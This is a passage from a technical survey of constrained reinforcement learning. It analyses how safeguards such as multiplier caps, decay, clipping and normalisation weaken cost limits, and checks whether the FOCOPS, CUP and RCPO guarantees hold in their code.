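where ε sets the strength of the decay. A programmer can end up with the same update by accident, by handing λ to a standard optimiser with weight decay switched on.

This changes the problem. The update corresponds to adding (ε/2)λ² to the inner minimisation, or equivalently to subtracting it when the multiplier's problem is written as a maximisation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) added such a term earlier. For a policy with violation v, the inner problem is now to minimise

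J_R − λv + (ε/2)λ²

The minimum is at λ = v/ε, and substituting it gives

J_R − v²/(2ε)

So the limit has become a quadratic penalty. Like the smooth penalties in the previous section, it has zero slope at the limit and therefore barely penalizes small violations.

With ε = 10 in the toy problem, the agent maximises 20√c − (c − 25)²/20. The marginal gain equals the marginal penalty when 10/√c = (c − 25)/10, at a cost of about 40.7, and the multiplier settles at 1.57. With ε = 1 the cost is 26.9, and with ε = 0.1 it is 25.2.

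Whenever λ settles at a positive value, the violation is ε times that value. In this respect decay is worse than a cap, because it moves the optimum for every positive ε, while a high enough cap leaves it unchanged. A designer could compensate with a stricter limit, but calculating that limit requires knowing λ*. For example, with ε = 10 and a stated limit of 5, the toy agent settles at exactly 25.

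Lu and colleagues prove more generally that decay adds a violation of order ε to whatever error the optimisation leaves. They choose ε in proportion to the accuracy they want, so a stricter target also makes the extra violation smaller. With decay, their two-loop algorithm needs roughly 1/α² gradient evaluations to reach an accuracy of α, instead of roughly 1/α⁴. But code that copies the update and keeps ε constant keeps the extra violation as well. The earlier bound of e/(C − λ*) does not help here. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the standard argument for small violations does not apply to the solutions of such regularised problems, and gives a separate proof.

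### Annealing

Annealing means changing a setting gradually on a schedule. People use the word for raising a penalty weight, lowering one, or tightening the limit itself, and these have quite different effects.

A rising weight lets the agent learn the task before safety starts to dominate, but the strength of the constraint depends on the final weight. Suppose a hinge weight starts at 0.1 and doubles at each stage. At the fifth stage the weight is 1.6 and the toy agent chooses a cost of 39, while at the sixth the weight is 3.2 and the cost is 25. Stopping one stage early therefore leaves the penalty soft instead of exact. With a fixed weighted sum instead of a hinge, the sixth stage overshoots, reducing the cost to 9.8.

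In non-convex problems, a low penalty weight early in training can lead to a violation that raising the weight later doesn't correct. In the cosine problem of the previous section, a low weight sends gradient descent to π/2, the worst violation. The slope of sin x is zero there, so the penalty's gradient is zero however much the weight rises afterwards, and training stays at that point. Ramirez and colleagues observed this with ordinary multiplier updates, which got stuck at an end of the interval for some limits.

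Lowering the weight late in training, for example to recover some return, softens the constraint once the weight drops below the level required for exactness. If a hinge weight starts at 4 and loses 1% per update, the toy agent keeps to the limit for 68 updates. Then the weight falls below 2, and after 100 updates it is 1.46 and the cost is about 47. An evaluation halfway through training would have found a compliant policy, and an average over the whole run might also look compliant.

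A schedule for the limit seems safer because λ can still rise, but training may end before the schedule does. If the limit falls steadily from 100 to 25 over 1,000 updates and the run stops after 800, the limit in force is 40, even if the paper reports 25. The multiplier also lags behind a moving limit. Near the end of this schedule, the cost is about 0.3 above the current limit with a step size of 0.01, and between 2 and 3 above it with a step size of 0.001. The lag disappears if training continues for a while at the final limit.

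### Clipping gradients

A single very long gradient can ruin a neural network policy, so training code commonly shortens any gradient longer than some maximum G. The effect depends on which gradient the code shortens.

Clipping the combined gradient, ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, reduces both parts by the same factor. The direction of the update remains the same, and a policy that was optimal before is still optimal. (With gradients from small batches of data there is some distortion, because the batches that contain rare accidents tend to have the longest gradients and lose the most.)

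Clipping the cost gradient separately is a different matter. The code shortens λ∇J_C to at most G, so the multiplier that reaches the policy is

min(λ, G/‖∇J_C‖)

where ‖∇J_C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. This is a cap, and a moving one. It is lowest where the cost gradient is longest, which is where a small change in the policy has the largest effect on safety.

If the toy agent adjusts c directly, the cost gradient has length 1, so a maximum of G = 1.5 acts as a cap of 1.5 on λ. The agent settles at a cost of 44.4. Here, though, the recorded λ doesn't show the saturation. Because the violation persists, λ keeps rising past 10 and then 100, while the policy update never uses more than 1.5.

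At a constrained optimum with an active limit, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient, so the clip is harmless only if G is at least the length of the reward gradient there. In the toy problem, that length is 2. Clipping the reward gradient to the same length as the cost gradient doesn't help. With G = 1 for both, the two gradients cancel at every cost up to 100 once λ reaches 1, and the agent stops wherever it is.

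### Clipping the cost

Some code caps the cost signal, typically so that a few extreme episodes don't destabilize the network that predicts future costs. The multiplier λ can't make up for this, because its updates use the capped cost instead of the actual cost.

Suppose 99% of episodes have a cost of 20 and 1% have a cost of 5,000. The true average is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 69.8, nearly three times the limit of 25. If costs are clipped at 100, each 5,000-cost episode counts as 100, and the measured average is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8. This is below the limit, so the constraint appears satisfied in the logs and λ falls, weakening the penalty even though the true average is still far above the limit.

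If each episode's cost is clipped at 100, keeping the average clipped cost at or below 25 guarantees that at most a quarter of episodes cost 100 or more, but the training signal doesn't reflect how far above 100 they go. A clip is harmless only if the cost can never exceed it. For example, a clip at 1,000 has no effect when an episode has 1,000 steps and each step costs 0 or 1. It also helps to clip only the signal that trains the policy and to update λ with the raw cost. The policy may still learn poorly from the clipped signal, but the raw cost still shows the violation and λ keeps rising.

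Clipping a signal exactly at the limit also turns a weighted sum into a hinge. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a minimum speed while using little power. For comparison with their Lagrangian method, they also clipped the reward at the target speed and subtracted a fixed weight times the power. Walking faster than the target earned nothing extra, so the clipped reward acted as a hinge penalty on falling short at each step.

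With a power weight of 0.003, the robot stood still for all five targets between 0.1 and 0.5 metres per second. The penalty for being too slow was smaller than the penalty for the power needed to move, so the target had no influence, as with a saturated multiplier. With a weight of 0.001 and a target of 0.5, the robot overshot by 0.13 metres per second and used 251 watts, while the Lagrangian method overshot by 0.05 and used 143 watts. Bohez and colleagues suggest that the clipped reward leads to overshooting because a margin protects against brief drops below the target speed. The clipped reward was therefore stricter than a limit on average speed when its relative weight was high enough, but it didn't get the robot to move when that weight was too low.

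### Dividing by 1 + λ

A large multiplier λ produces large updates. A common fix is to divide the objective by 1 + λ, which, according to OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, the library does in its Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The reward then gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 99, for example, these are 0.01 and 0.99. The cost's weight is still λ times the reward's, so for any fixed λ the division doesn't change which policy is best.

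Dividing the penalized reward by 1 + λ can cause problems if the code adds another term afterward. Many algorithms include a bonus for random actions to encourage exploration. If this bonus isn't divided too, its weight relative to the reward grows by a factor of 1 + λ, which is 100 at λ = 99. The added randomness may itself cause accidents.

The multiplier's own update also has to use the plain violation, J_C − d. With an automatic differentiation library, a designer can easily make the mistake of using the gradient of the normalised objective for λ as well. That gradient is proportional to J_R + J_C − d, so it depends on the size of the return. In the toy problem, this update would keep raising λ until the cost was about 1.4. Subtracting a constant 200 from every return should change nothing, but with this update λ would settle at 1.25 and the cost at 64.

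Bohez and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the multiplier's gradient from the constraint term only. They use the same normalisation, written as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1), but limit the sigmoid's input so that the weight on the unconstrained part of the objective never falls below a small number ε. The constraint's weight can then be at most (1 − ε)/ε times as large, which is 99 times for ε = 0.01 and 9 times for ε = 0.1. Either value would be enough in the toy problem, where ε only has to be below a third, but a task with a λ* of 50 would need the smaller value.

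### Softmax multipliers

With several constraints, the corresponding function is the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Roy and colleagues give each constraint a number z_k and the reward a number a_0. The ratio of constraint k's weight to the reward's weight is exp(z_k − a_0), which has no upper bound if z_k has none. If the code caps z_k at z_max, the ratio cannot exceed exp(z_max − a_0). That limit is 148 when z_max − a_0 is 5, but only 1.65 when it is 0.5, which is too little for the toy problem.

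An experiment with an impossible constraint showed the need for such normalisation. For the first 7.5 million steps, a simulated agent had to avoid ever touching the ground. For the last 2.5 million, the limit was feasible. During the impossible phase, the ordinary multiplier kept growing, the errors of the network that predicts returns and costs rose sharply, and performance collapsed. Training remained stable with softmax weights.

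The stability makes the run harder to monitor. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the agent cannot satisfy the constraint. But a softmax weight flattens out as it approaches 1, which looks much like convergence, so it is better to record z_k or the ratio.

### Normalising reward and cost

Reward and cost often differ in size by orders of magnitude, so programmers also divide each by its own standard deviation. This changes the unit of λ. If σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of reward and cost, a multiplier of λ on the normalised signals equals

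λ·σ_R/σ_C

on the original ones. Let σ_R be 5 and σ_C be 20 in the toy problem. A cap of 5 then looks generous, since λ* is 2, but it amounts to 1.25 in the original units, and the agent settles at a cost of 64. The normalised multiplier would have to reach 8. Without a cap, λ simply rises until it gets there.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for fine-tuning language models, it is less obvious whether to combine reward and cost before or after standardising them. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Combining first seems to preserve the intended balance between reward and cost, because it divides both by the same number within each group.

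Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and found that combining first worked worse. They trained a model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. When they combined first, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell towards zero. Compliance still didn't reach the target, and the car's progress along its route kept increasing for much of training.

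A likely explanation is that the divisor differs from group to group. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.01, the cost has a weight of 0.99, and all the answers in a group are equally safe. Subtracting the group average then removes the cost and leaves only the reward term, scaled by 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.01, so the reward counts at full strength. If one answer in a hundred is unsafe and groups have eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no unsafe answer. Raising λ further does not reduce the reward's effect in those groups. Standardising the reward and cost separately preserves the factor of 0.01.

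The distortion can also strengthen a constraint. In a small grid world where the agent had to avoid lava and low battery levels, combining first drove both violation rates close to zero, far below the permitted 1%, even though the learned multipliers were small.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate standardisation does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian objective. It still seems the better choice because the multiplier keeps its influence, but a cap derived from raw returns and costs no longer applies. Separate standardisation also didn't guarantee that the model met its limits. On difficult test scenes, the model stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of cases, below the 99% target but above the 88.7% it achieved when they combined the terms before standardising. These scenes were harder than the training ones, so the shortfall may reflect poor generalisation as well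 as weak enforcement.

### Which safeguards soften a constraint

The table assumes each safeguard is used alone. "Conditionally harmless" means the safeguard preserves the constrained optimum if the condition in the last column holds.

| Safeguard | Effect on the constraint | Condition or size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small dual step size | Conditionally harmless | λ_0 plus η times the summed violations can reach λ* with room to spare |
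| Decaying dual step size | Conditionally harmless | As above, with the sum of all step sizes; a geometric schedule sets a permanent ceiling |
| One-way updates | Harmless | The agent may give up return by being safer than required |
| Multiplier decay | Softening | Leaves a violation of ε times the final multiplier |
| Rising hinge weight | Conditionally harmless | The final weight is high enough for exactness, and early training has not become stuck |
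| Falling hinge weight | Softening | Starts when the weight drops below the level needed for exactness |
| Gradually tightened limit | Conditionally harmless | The schedule reaches d and training continues afterwards |
| Clipping the combined gradient | Harmless | Small batches can introduce some bias |
| Clipping the cost gradient alone | Conditionally harmless | G is at least the length of the reward gradient at the optimum |
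| Clipping the cost | Softening | No effect only if costs never exceed the clip |
| Dividing by 1 + λ | Conditionally harmless | λ responds to the plain violation, and no other term stays outside the division |
| Sigmoid or softmax multipliers | Conditionally harmless | Any bound on their inputs allows a ratio above λ* |
| Separate normalisation of reward and cost | Conditionally harmless | Any cap exceeds λ* after conversion to the new units |
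| Standardising the combined signal within groups | Softening in some tasks | Groups with equal costs push for reward at full strength, whatever λ is |

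## Which published guarantees survive in the code that is run

Published algorithms often come with a safety theorem, but the code that produced the results usually runs a simplified version of the algorithm. Many of the simplifications are the safeguards described above. A small step size or a high cap may leave the optimum unchanged but still violate a condition that the proof needs.

Checking a theorem against its code starts with listing the theorem's assumptions and its conclusion, including which policy the conclusion applies to and at what point in training. The next step is to find the line of code that computes each quantity. A number that comes from solving an equation in the theorem may be a constant in the settings file, and a range that is infinite in the proof may have an upper limit in the program. It also helps to put the experiments' settings into the formula, because a correct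 bound can be too loose to rule out any outcome.

### The FOCOPS bound

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS, an algorithm that updates the policy in two steps. It first finds the best policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and stays close to the current policy. Closeness means that the KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averages at most δ over the states. It then trains the network to approximate that best policy.

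The ideal policy has an explicit formula. It multiplies the current probability of each action by

exp((A − λA_C)/τ)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A is the action's advantage, meaning the extra return it brings compared with the current policy's average in that state, and A_C is the same for cost. The temperature τ controls how far the new policy moves. (The paper writes ν for the multiplier and λ for the temperature.) In the theory, λ and τ both come from solving a small optimisation problem afresh at every update.

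If the current policy is feasible, the ideal policy satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The second term is slack. It arises because the cost estimate uses the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others.

The square root in the formula above covers only 2δ, which can be checked against a second paper. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) states the same type of bound with a slack of 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference in action probabilities. That distance is at most √(δ/2), and multiplying the two gives the formula above.

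The FOCOPS experiments use δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. With ε_C = 1, the slack is 0.2 × 0.99/0.0001 = 1,980. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound allows nearly twenty times the highest possible cost. Reducing the slack to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005.

Setting ε_C to 1 is perhaps pessimistic, since a policy that has barely changed has average advantages near zero. If the policy changes by exactly δ in every state and no advantage exceeds 1 in absolute value, ε_C is at most 0.2 and the slack is at most 396, which is still far above 100.

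The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one update to the next, because it assumes a feasible starting policy and the previous update may have left the policy over the limit by the amount of the slack.

### What the FOCOPS code does instead

Zhang and colleagues describe three changes that make the algorithm practical. They fix the temperature by hand, at 1.5 in the main experiments. Because the temperature is not recomputed, the formula no longer keeps the policy within δ of the old one, so the code ignores states in which the policy has already moved too far and ends the update once the average KL divergence exceeds δ. These two checks are probably a reasonable substitute.

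The change to the multiplier is more serious. In the theory, λ takes whatever value keeps the next policy's estimated cost within the limit. Finding that value by gradient descent requires the ideal policy's average cost advantage. The code sets this term to zero, on the grounds that the ideal policy is close to the current one. This leaves the ordinary update from the first section, λ ← λ + η(J_C − d), applied once per iteration with a step size of 0.01.

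λ now responds to violations after they happen. Suppose the toy agent is at a cost of 25 with λ = 0. The theoretical multiplier would jump to the value that keeps the cost at 25. The multiplier in the code stays at 0 because there is no violation yet, and the agent exceeds the limit. It must then accumulate the 200 units of violation calculated earlier before λ reaches 2.

The last change caps λ, at 2 in the main experiments. The bound assumes that the ideal policy keeps its estimated cost within the cost limit d, but after these changes it no longer has to. The network also imitates that policy imperfectly, which adds an error the bound never covered. The limit on the size of each update mostly survives, so the cost tends to change gradually, but it isn't guaranteed to stay below d.

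Libraries may also change the published update. According to OmniSafe's *First Order Algorithms*, the library divides A − λA_C by 1 + λ, which the paper does not do. If the KL term stays undivided, as in the paper's update, this has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by 1 + λ. At λ = 2, the pulls towards reward and towards safer actions are both a third as strong, so the correction is slower but has the same direction.

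### Reading the cap sweep

Zhang and colleagues tested caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and infinity (no cap) on six simulated robots with speed limits. A cap of 2 did best, and removing it lowered performance by 0.3% on average, so they call FOCOPS generally insensitive to the cap. An appendix reports costs as fractions of an unconstrained PPO agent's cost. The limit was half that agent's cost, so a compliant run should have a cost of about 0.50.

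| Cap | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer cost | Ant cost | Average cost, six robots | Average return, six robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

With a cap of 1, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are well over the limit. That cap also gives the highest average return, so someone who compared only returns would choose it.

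The table's scaling is probably slightly off. Ant appears to exceed its limit by 10% at every cap, but in the main results, which also use a cap of 2, its cost is 102.75 against a limit of 103.12. The same comparison puts HalfCheetah's limit near 0.47 in the table's units, so its cost with a cap of 1 was about 30% over the limit.

Raising the cap above 2 makes little difference, most likely because λ never reached it. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, caps of 5, 10 and infinity give identical results, as expected if the clamp never acted. The sweep suggests that HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed a λ between 1 and 2, and that the other robots needed no more than about 1. Zhang and colleagues divide advantages by their standard deviation before each policy update, which may explain why the same cap works for robots whose returns range from about 30 to 4,500.

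The cap sweep is evidence about six robots at one limit, half the unconstrained cost. In the toy problem, a cap of 2 on the multiplier is just high enough for a limit of 25, but a limit of 4 requires a multiplier of 5. Zhang and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with limits at a quarter and three quarters of the unconstrained cost and report that it adapted well, but they did not sweep the cap at those limits. The sweep also measures final costs, so it cannot support a theorem about every update.

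The appendix repeats the sweep for two Lagrangian baselines, where the cap on the multiplier clearly mattered. Removing the cap from the Lagrangian version of PPO lowered the average return from 0.66 (with a cap of 1) to 0.55, while the cost barely changed. With the Lagrangian version of TRPO, another standard algorithm, Swimmer's cost was 0.53 with a cap of 2 and 0.78 without one. So an unbounded multiplier doesn't guarantee safety either, possibly because it swings too far before training ends.

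Yang and colleagues later ran FOCOPS, again with a cap of 2. On Hopper, the cost was 102.3 against a limit of 83, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 81.84 against 82.75. On a navigation task from Safety Gym, the cost was 34.67 against a limit of 25. The cap may not have caused these violations, since the two groups used different batch sizes, among other things. Still, a cap needs checking in each new set of experiments, even if it was harmless in an earlier one.

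### CUP's theorem and its safety margin

The algorithm that Yang and colleagues propose is called CUP, for constrained update projection. It first improves the return without regard to cost. Then it projects the result back towards safety by looking for the policy closest to the improved one whose estimated cost is within the limit. Their theorem bounds the cost after each such update:

J_C ≤ d + ι·β·√(2χ)·ε/(1 − γ̃)

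Here χ is the KL divergence of the first step, and ε is an error term similar to the one in FOCOPS. β weights a safety margin that tightens the cost constraint as the policy moves further from the old one. γ̃ and ι depend on the discount factor and a setting of the advantage estimator, and ι also grows with the number of states.

The slack is about 93,000 for a process with 1,000 states, using the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and estimator setting of 0.95, and with β = ε = 1 and χ = 0.02. The bound is infinite for the simulated robots because their positions and speeds are continuous, which gives them infinitely many states.

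The theorem also appears to be wrong about the role of β, the weight of the safety margin. The slack in the formula vanishes as β goes to zero, so Yang and colleagues conclude that safety is guaranteed in the limit, but removing a margin can't make the policy safer. The proof cites an earlier proposition whose error term has a factor of 2, and it replaces the 2 with β. The proposition as stated gives a slack without β, from which one may subtract the margin. The printed bound then follows only if β is at least 1.

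This matters because the implementation drops the margin. In the paper's summary of its own implementation, the projection step minimises the KL divergence plus the multiplier times a scaled cost advantage, with no β term. The CUP code in OmniSafe (2023) minimises the same two terms. Read literally, the theorem would promise zero violation for such a program. In the paper's experiments, CUP met the limit on average for all five of the robots in the main results table, but on Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 its average costs were 24.74, 26.67, 30.81 and 29.41. (The discussion describes the run with 26.67 as within the safety region.)

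The code also departs from the theory in how it computes the multiplier λ, using the same approximation as FOCOPS. It updates λ from the current policy's measured violation instead of solving for the value that would bring the projection within the limit. The paper's update rule keeps λ from falling below zero but sets no upper bound, while the table of settings lists a maximum of 2.

### A user's report about CUP in SafePO

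SafePO is another open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Issues about cup*, GoodEureka described a SafePO run of CUP from September 2025 on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. The multiplier very quickly reached its upper bound of 0.2. The projection step usually stopped after a single update because the policy had already exceeded the KL divergence limit. The algorithm could not reduce the cost effectively, and GoodEureka wrote that it seemed to degrade into PPO, which ignores cost.

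The settings posted with the report make the quick saturation plausible. The multiplier starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035. With the plain update, a violation of 6 takes it past 0.2 in one step. If the program uses an optimiser such as Adam, whose early steps are about as large as the learning rate, passing 0.2 takes about six of the run's 500 updates.

The reported cap is a tenth of the one in the CUP paper, although they are comparable only if both programs scale the cost advantage the same way. A low cap has a slightly different effect here than in the Lagrangian methods, because the projection step weighs cost against distance from the improved policy. When the weight on cost is too low, the projection stops before it reaches the limit, and the next improvement step raises the return again.

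This is one user's account of a single run. A mirror of the page shows no reply from the developers, so the cap could be a deliberate choice, a mistake or something the user changed. The account also doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of early stopping, and if the step ends after one update, raising the cap to 2 might not help much. In the paper, CUP stayed within the limit on an earlier version of this task, which suggests that the problem, if it is general, lies in the implementation.

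The OmniSafe version of CUP logs both the multiplier and the iteration at which the projection step stopped, so a user can spot the pattern without reading the code.

### RCPO's convergence argument

Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm, RCPO, eventually converges to a policy that meets the limit if certain conditions hold. The proof requires the policy to learn faster than the multiplier λ, with the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinking towards zero. The policy then settles at a local optimum of J_R − λJ_C before λ changes much, and λ rises or falls according to how far the policy's cost at that optimum is above or below the limit.

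Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the parameters can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that random errors average out. Under these conditions and some standard assumptions about noise and stability, the policy and multiplier converge to a fixed point.

RCPO may still converge to a fixed point that violates the limit, because it keeps λ between zero and λ_max, and the general convergence theorem allows λ to saturate at λ_max. A separate lemma rules this out by setting λ_max to infinity and assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. λ then keeps growing as long as the violation persists, until the cost dominates the objective and the policy descends to one of these feasible minima. For a robot with a torque limit, standing still with zero torque would be such a minimum.

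Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that when this assumption fails, the constraint is only "a regularizing term", and λ_max sets its maximum strength.

Convergence requires λ to stay bounded, which a finite cap ensures, but the feasibility lemma removes the cap and has to assume that λ settles anyway. The cosine problem from the section on caps shows that it might not. Its cost, sin x, has only one local minimum between 0 and π/2, at x = 0, which is feasible. But gradient descent can get stuck at π/2, and then λ grows forever and the violation never shrinks. Noise in the gradients would eventually move x away from π/2. A finite cap would be enough for both results if it were so high that no infeasible policy was a resting point at λ_max, but that is hard to verify for a neural network.

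In RCPO's published pseudocode, λ has a lower bound of zero but no upper bound. The step size restricts λ instead. In the robot experiments, it starts at 0.0000005 and is multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update. The convergence condition fails because it requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum, and these add up to 500. In practice this hardly matters, because the step size falls by only 0.1% over a million updates.

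The length of the run matters more. Each robot trained on a million samples, so even with one multiplier update per sample, the step sizes add up to at most 0.5. The highest average torque in the paper's comparison was 40.8%, against a limit of 25%. If the program records torque as a fraction, a constant excess of 15.8 percentage points would raise λ from 0 to about 0.08 by the end of training. That may well be enough, since a fixed weight of 0.1 brought the same robot's torque down to 13.9%. But RCPO finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, which a still-rising multiplier or noise could explain equally well.

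RCPO correctly updates λ using the original constraint, while the policy learns from a discounted penalty that is easier to estimate. A violation of the original constraint therefore still raises λ, as it does when only the policy's cost signal is clipped. The discounted penalty must still lead the policy to a feasible point, and a second theorem assumes that it does.

### From averages to single episodes

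All three guarantees concern expected cost, and meeting a limit on average during training doesn't mean that the next few episodes will meet it. Zhang and colleagues tested this for FOCOPS. For each robot, they chose the training run with the highest return among those that ended within the limit, then ran its policy for ten episodes with new random seeds. The average cost was over the limit for three of the six robots, by 2%, 4% and 7%. Only the 7% excess is clearly more than noise. Choosing the run with the highest return probably favoured policies whose costs in training were low by chance.

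Discounting weakens the connection further. FOCOPS updates its multiplier using the discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 99% of the weight falls on the first 460 steps of an episode that can last 1,000. A robot that broke the speed limit only in the second half of a full-length episode would barely change the multiplier.

A guarantee for each episode requires control within the episode, for example by tracking how much of the cost budget is left and choosing actions that cannot exceed it. If only the average cost is kept at or below d, Markov's inequality still gives a weak bound of d/x on the share of episodes with a cost of x or more.

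The table lists the main types of guarantee. The last column assumes that the safeguard in the third column is active.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What breaks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit met at convergence (RCPO) | λ can rise as far as necessary and then settles; every local minimum of the cost is feasible | A cap below the required multiplier, multiplier decay, or a run too short for the step size | A penalty of finite strength |
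| Limit met at every update | Each update starts from a feasible policy, uses the exact cost and solves for its own λ | A multiplier that responds only to past violations | Correction after the violation has happened |
| Bounded violation at every update (FOCOPS, CUP) | As above, but with estimated costs and a small KL divergence | A capped or reactive multiplier, or a projection step that stops early | Gradual changes in cost, with no useful numerical bound |
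| Bounded violation after training | The cap is above λ*, strong duality holds and training is close to optimal | A cap at or below λ* | The weaker bound, in which the violation is at most the extra return plus the optimisation error, divided by the cap |
| Limit met in each episode | The agent tracks cost within the episode and always has a safe action available | Training on average cost, even with a perfect multiplier | Markov's inequality, if the average really meets the limit |

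## How often published methods cap or fix the multiplier

No published audit appears to have counted how many safe reinforcement learning methods cap their multiplier. The closest thing to one is probably a table in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) that lists the training settings of 12 algorithms. It has rows for the multiplier's starting value and learning rate but none for an upper bound, although the FOCOPS and CUP papers both used a cap of 2.

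The small count below gives a limited picture of the practice. Its 22 entries are nine algorithms from the open-source libraries OmniSafe, SafePO and FSRL, and 13 papers from 2025 and 2026 in which policies are trained under a constraint. Versions of one method built on different base algorithms, such as PPO and TRPO, count once. If a paper gives multiplier settings only for a baseline, the entry is that baseline.

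| Group | Sorting rule | Entries (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | The update keeps λ at or above zero, with no upper bound by default | 4 |
| Cap with a stated reason | The source explains the size of the cap | 2 |
| Cap without a reason | The source gives a cap but doesn't explain its size | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | The designer sets the weight on violations before training | 3 |
| Not stated | The evidence doesn't settle the range | 11 |

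The evidence comes from appendices, settings tables, documentation and individual source files, not whole repositories, so methods in the last group may have a cap elsewhere in their code.

### Explicit caps

O3SRL, an algorithm that learns from recorded data, shows most clearly that the choice of cap can matter. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts λ to a range from zero to C and compares three values of C. On a simulated drone task, the cost was 13.32 with C = 2, which is over 13 times the threshold. It was 0.23 with C = 5 and 0.00 with C = 10. The paper recommends C = 5 because it kept costs low and returns high across the tasks. That is a reasonable basis for using it on similar tasks with similar limits, but not with stricter limits. On a task where costs were already low, a larger C could reduce the return. Raising a cap that is already high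 enough doesn't change the constrained optimum, so the lower return probably comes from how the algorithm searches the range.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains its caps, but bases them on return. Its method adjusts λ from episode to episode while a trained model is in use. To choose the cap, the researchers tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and took the largest value up to which average return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0. This gave caps of 1, 10 or 30, depending on the task.

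That rule can select a cap that is too low to enforce the limit. In the toy problem, a multiplier of 1 leaves the return at 200, and the next value tested, 3, lowers it to 67. The rule would therefore set the cap to 1, and the agent would behave as if it had no limit. In the paper's experiments, the caps seem to have been high enough, since the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap. But some runs could still have reached the cap, because the average would also be 46% if 46% of runs were at the cap and the rest had a multiplier of zero.

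The other two caps are library defaults. FSRL gives its version of FOCOPS a cap of 2 and a step size of 0.01, with a default cost limit of 10. The documentation doesn't explain the cap. The original FOCOPS paper used the same cap, but it set each cost limit as a fraction of an unconstrained agent's cost. In the toy problem, λ* is 3.16 at a limit of 10, so an agent with a cap of 2 would settle at a cost of 25, two and a half times the limit.

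SafePO's version of CUP caps the multiplier at 0.2, as GoodEureka reported. The settings file posted with that report lists the multiplier's starting value and learning rate but not the cap, so a method isn't counted as uncapped just because its settings file doesn't list a cap.

### Uncapped multipliers and fixed penalties

The settings listed for PPO-Lag, OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO, don't include an upper bound on the multiplier λ, so the default in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* applies and λ is uncapped. *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating agents, give update rules that keep λ from becoming negative but set no upper bound.

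CSPO is the fourth uncapped entry because its printed algorithm sets no upper limit on λ. Its convergence analysis, however, restricts λ to between zero and λ_max, and the number of steps it guarantees grows with λ_max. A count based on the theorem would make CSPO a capped method.

An uncapped multiplier doesn't guarantee compliance. Belouadah and colleagues trained PPO-Lag in OmniSafe on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, and the average cost exceeded the limit on four. Only the swimming robot's cost, 30.5, exceeded it by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty.

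The three fixed penalties differ in how they treat the limit. P3O, the hinge method by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, had a weight of 20 in the same experiments. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hinge, and proves that it preserves the optimum of each policy update if the weight σ is at least as large as that update's highest multiplier. Since σ is constant, guaranteeing this for every update requires a σ at least as large as the highest multiplier in the whole run, which nobody knows beforehand.

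*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, a penalty that starts before the agent reaches the limit. An ordinary logarithmic barrier becomes infinitely steep at the limit. To keep training stable, the paper replaces the last part of the barrier with a straight line of slope τ, so the penalty per unit of cost never exceeds τ. Its theorem gives an implicit multiplier of at most τ, which a search for the word "cap" or for an upper bound on λ would miss. In the toy problem, τ = 1.5 leads to a cost of 44.4, the same as capping the multiplier at 1.5, while τ = 4 keeps the cost at about 24.9.

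### Methods whose range is unclear

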